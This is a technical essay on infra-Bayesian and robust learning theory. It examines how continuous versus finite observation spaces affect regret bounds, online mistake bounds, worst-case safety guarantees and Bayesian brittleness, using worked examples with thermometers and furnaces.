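*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gives a polynomial-time learner for continuous outcomes. Arms and outcomes are points in Euclidean balls. A model specifies linear equations between the arm and the mean outcome, and nature may choose any distribution whose mean satisfies them. A simple version of the learner plays one arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes, which estimates the mean to within about 1/√n. It keeps an ellipsoid of arm–mean pairs that it considers possible and enlarges it when an average falls outside. If some arm has no possible mean, the learner tries that arm next; otherwise it picks the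 arm with the best worst case. Over T rounds, setting n = T^(2/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The full algorithm improves this to √T, which no learner can beat by more than logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

The theorem excludes models whose equations are nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. Suppose outcomes are points (x, y) in the unit disc, the reward is x, and the model requires the mean of y to be 1. Only the point (0, 1) qualifies, so the worst-case reward is 0. If the correct mean is 0.9999, the worst-case reward is about −0.014, so even with bounded outcomes, an error of 0.0001 in the model changes the worst-case reward by about 141 times as much.

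Unbounded outcomes cause a more serious problem, which neither paper treats. In a simple example, a safe arm always pays 0, and a risky arm has a mean payment of either 1 or −1. If the mean is −1, nature makes the risky arm pay −1 every time. If the mean is 1, nature makes it pay 2T² − 1 with probability 1/T² and −1 otherwise. The chance that the large payment appears in T rounds is at most 1/T, so the agent almost certainly sees the same payments in both cases. If it plays the risky arm in at least half of the rounds, it loses at least about T/2 when the mean is −1, and if it plays the risky arm less often, it falls short by at least about T/2 when the mean is 1. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two cases.

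The infra-Bayesian tail condition does not exclude this example. As T grows, nature's distributions put nearly all their probability on −1, so they are uniformly tight. But tightness controls the expectations of bounded payoffs, and this payoff is unbounded. A bound on the variance would exclude the example, and would also bring the average of n payments back to within roughly a constant multiple of 1/√n of its mean.

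### The cost of finer observations

Appel and Kosoy also treat episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions per state. Their algorithm's regret bound after T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, when the total reward in an episode is suitably bounded. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), though one factor of H comes from a different reward scale. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient.

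Rewards in this problem may be any numbers between 0 and 1. The proof replaces a reward of, say, 0.3 with a random bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, which preserves the mean. This replacement does not work for states, because the best action may depend on the exact state.

If the states are the 4,096 readings of a 12-bit thermometer, with two actions and one step per episode, the new bound is uninformative until T exceeds S³A, about 140 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier bound becomes informative after about 8,000 episodes and remains smaller than the new one until T reaches S⁷A, about 4 × 10²⁵. Both bounds grow without limit as the number of states increases. A result for continuous states needs an assumption that relates nearby states, such as the continuity that the theorems on quantisation assume.

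In another learning problem, the possible rates of learning depend on the observations. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that sees an instance and predicts a set of labels. The prediction is correct if it contains the label that then appears and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, physics limits where a car can be a moment from now but does not determine what the driver will do. Instances may come from any set, but the set of labels is finite, so Kosoy's car example rounds the car's position and orientation to the accuracy of the measurements.

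For every class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is either bounded, of order √N up to logarithmic factors, or of order N. It is always bounded when there are finitely many instances. In one of Kosoy's examples, the label must be 1 at one unknown count k and can be 0 or 1 at every other count. With n possible counts, the learner can limit itself to n − 1 mistakes, but with unlimited counts, nature can force about √N. Nature shows the same count with label 1 until the learner predicts that only 1 is possible, and then shows label 0. If the learner has not made that prediction after about √N repetitions, the count turns out to be k, and all of the learner's predictions there were too wide.

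Ordinary online learning is the special case in which each hypothesis allows one label per instance. Suppose an agent must learn the reading above which a valve should be shut. A 12-bit gauge allows 4,097 different threshold rules. If the agent always follows the majority of the rules that remain possible, it makes at most 12 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If the reading can be any number in [0,1], the agent can be wrong at every step, even though [0,1] is compact. Nature can always choose a reading inside the interval of thresholds that remain possible and make the agent's answer wrong.

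The bound holds again if there is a margin around the true threshold, for example if no reading comes within 0.001 of it. The agent can then guess by comparing each reading with the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. Each mistake at least halves this interval, which cannot become shorter than 0.001, so the agent makes at most 9 mistakes.

Randomness in the readings can also make learning easier. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* cites work on smoothed adversaries, which must draw each instance from a distribution with density below a fixed bound. Under this restriction, online learning is as easy as learning from independent samples. The distributions satisfying this bound form a credal set, so an infra-Bayesian agent could express the restriction as a hypothesis.

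### A guarantee with a sharp threshold

Suppose a machine is safe when its temperature is below 100 degrees, and an agent's utility is 1 if the machine is safe and 0 otherwise. The agent knows only that the temperature will be at least 0 and below 100, so its belief is the set of all distributions on temperatures in that range. Every such distribution has expected utility 1, so the worst-case expected utility is also 1.

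But a credal set has to be closed. The distributions concentrated at 99.9, 99.99, 99.999, … converge weakly to the one concentrated at 100, so the closure contains that distribution too. This makes the worst case 0, even though the machine hasn't changed.

If readings come in whole degrees, the set is already closed and the worst case stays at 1. *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* states more generally that two sets of distributions with the same closed convex hull have the same lower expectation (worst-case value). This holds for every utility when there are finitely many outcomes, and for bounded continuous utilities on a continuum with weak closure. Each distribution added by the closure is a limit of distributions in the original set, so its expectation is a limit of theirs and cannot lie below their infimum.

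If the utility is made continuous, the worst case for the same belief depends on which side of the 100-degree limit is smoothed. If utility is 1 up to 99 degrees and falls linearly to 0 at 100, the worst case is 0 both before and after closure, because the belief allows readings arbitrarily close to 100. If utility instead stays at 1 up to 100 and falls to 0 at 101, the worst case is 1 both before and after closure.

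A margin removes the ambiguity. If the agent knows that readings are at most 99, its belief is closed, and both continuous utilities and the sharp one have a worst case of 1.

A margin is still needed after changing the topology. Cutting the line just below 100 makes the belief closed and keeps its value of 1. But as with the earlier cut at 20 degrees, the infra-Bayesian tail condition then requires a bound on the probability of readings close to the cut, which is a margin that may fail with small probability.

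An agent that learns its forecasts faces the same problem. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster converges to every true incomplete model in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares expectations of functions with limited size and slope. This is weaker than convergence in total variation, which would bound the error in the probability of every event. Forecasts can therefore converge to certainty that the reading is 100 while each gives probability 1 to a reading below 100.

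The metric does yield a safety bound when there is a margin. Suppose distances between readings are measured in degrees, and a forecast is within distance d of a distribution under which the next reading never exceeds 99. A function that is 0 up to 99, rises linearly to 1 at 100, and stays at 1 thereafter has a maximum and slope of 1, so its expectations under the two distributions differ by at most (1 + 1)d. The probability of a reading of 100 or more under the forecast is therefore at most 2d. If the margin is 0.1 degrees instead of 1, the slope is 10 and the bound becomes 11d.

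### Updating on a precise reading

Precise observations can also make Bayesian conclusions unstable. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, report that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. They also report that, for continuous systems and their discretisations, an arbitrarily small change in the prior and the models can cause an arbitrarily large change in the posterior value of a quantity of interest. This can happen when there is only finite information about the process that generates the data.

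In a simplified example, an inspector gives probability 1/2 each to "safe" and "unsafe", and under both models a sensor reading is uniform on [0,1]. The sensor reports six decimal places. After any reading, the posterior probability of "unsafe" is still 1/2. If the "safe" model is changed to give the reported value probability 0, with that millionth of probability moved elsewhere, the posterior probability of "unsafe" becomes 1. The change has to be chosen to fit the reading, but it is tiny, and it gets smaller as the sensor becomes more precise. If the sensor had only two possible readings, each with probability 1/2, moving a millionth would hardly affect the posterior.

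*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes one source of instability as an extreme case of dilation, in which evidence widens the range of posterior probabilities across a set of models. Both papers suggest that Bayesian inference in a continuous world may be missing a stability condition, similar to the one in numerical analysis that keeps the simulation of a continuous equation from becoming unstable.

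Plans made before the reading do not have this instability. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and every distribution changes by at most a millionth in total variation, then each policy's expected payoff and worst-case expected payoff also change by at most a millionth, on any observation space. The infra-Bayesian update is designed to preserve the agent's original plan, so it should avoid much of the problem, though this inference does not appear in the papers. An agent that conditions each distribution separately and then takes the worst case does not have this protection.

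### Exactly optimal and nearly optimal policies

Suppose an agent sets the temperature of a furnace. Its reward is the temperature divided by 100 if the temperature is below 100, and 0 otherwise. If it can only choose whole degrees, the best setting is 99. If it can choose any real number, no setting is best, because for every setting below 100 there is a higher one, still below 100, that earns more.

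An exactly optimal policy may not exist when there is a continuum of actions. In a known environment with finitely many actions and bounded, discounted rewards, one exists even when observations are real numbers, because in every state some action attains the maximum value. For worst-case planning over a continuum of actions, guaranteeing even a near-optimal policy may require extra assumptions, since a supremum of infima need not be measurable.

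Regret bounds hardly depend on whether the optimum is attained. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm minimises exactly in every round. If it only came within 1/T of the minimum each time, then by their argument the total regret over all T rounds would increase by at most 2.

The difference can matter more for safety. In the furnace problem, every improvement moves the setting closer to the temperature at which the reward collapses. A setting of 99.99 degrees is nearly optimal in the model, but a heater with an error of 0.1 degrees could overshoot the limit. Multiplying the reward by a factor that falls linearly from 1 at 99 degrees to 0 at 100 makes the reward continuous, so an optimum exists, and it is at exactly 99, one degree below the limit.

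A small loss in expected utility may also reflect a small chance of a serious event. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and a disaster lowers it from 1 to 0, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum may cause an avoidable disaster with probability 0.01. The tolerance has to be small compared with the harm, on finite spaces as well as continuous ones.

The table compares several of these conclusions for three kinds of observation.

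| Conclusion | Finitely many | In [0,1] | In R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of order √T with finitely many actions and rewards in [0,1], up to a factor that depends on the number of actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low regret when a model fixes only the mean of the reward | Yes | Yes | With a variance bound, for example |
| Bounded number of mistakes in learning a threshold online | Yes | With a margin | With a margin and a bounded range |
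| Closing the belief leaves the worst case of a sharp safety limit unchanged | Yes | With a margin | With a margin |
| Exactly optimal policy in a known environment with finitely many actions and bounded, discounted rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Scaffolding or claims about the world

One can reasonably treat the observation space as a technical choice that makes proofs possible but has little to do with alignment, and researchers in this area often do. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* mentions in a footnote that the arms could form any compact Polish space. Kosoy notes in a footnote to *Ambiguous Online Learning* that infinite label sets are possible but bring complications, and leaves them out.

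The difficulties that these researchers connect with alignment do not come from continuous observations. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* stresses environments that match none of the learner's hypotheses, especially environments that contain other agents. If two players each prepare for a class of opponents, the strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it, in which case at least one player faces an opponent outside its hypotheses. This can happen even in games with finitely many moves. The paper presents its computationally efficient learner as a small step towards solving the alignment problem.

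Appel and Kosoy similarly object that an exact Markov model of the real world would have an astronomically large state space. Having a finite number of states would not help, just as it does not help with the camera's possible images.

The hypotheses that replace finiteness are substantive assumptions about the world, and they can be false of a real environment. A machine may run at 99.99 degrees, an opponent may choose inputs at a classifier's threshold, and an investment may have rare losses too large for any useful variance bound. A false assumption can invalidate a safety guarantee. Owhadi and colleagues identify a gap of this kind in Bayesian inference when they ask for a stability condition.

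Rounding the observations does not remove the need for such assumptions. In the finite theorems, the same difficulties appear as large constants, such as the factor S³ in the tabular bound or the logarithm of the number of readings in the threshold problem. The brittleness results also apply to discretised systems. This suggests that a finite model mainly changes where an assumption appears, although this claim is not in any of the papers.

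Some of these assumptions are easier to test than others. A single reading of 99.5 refutes the claim that the temperature never exceeds 99, but no finite set of readings with limited precision can distinguish "below 100" from "at most 100". In the risky-arm example, T rounds of data almost never include the payment that determines the mean, so a bound on the variance would have to come from knowledge of how the payments arise.
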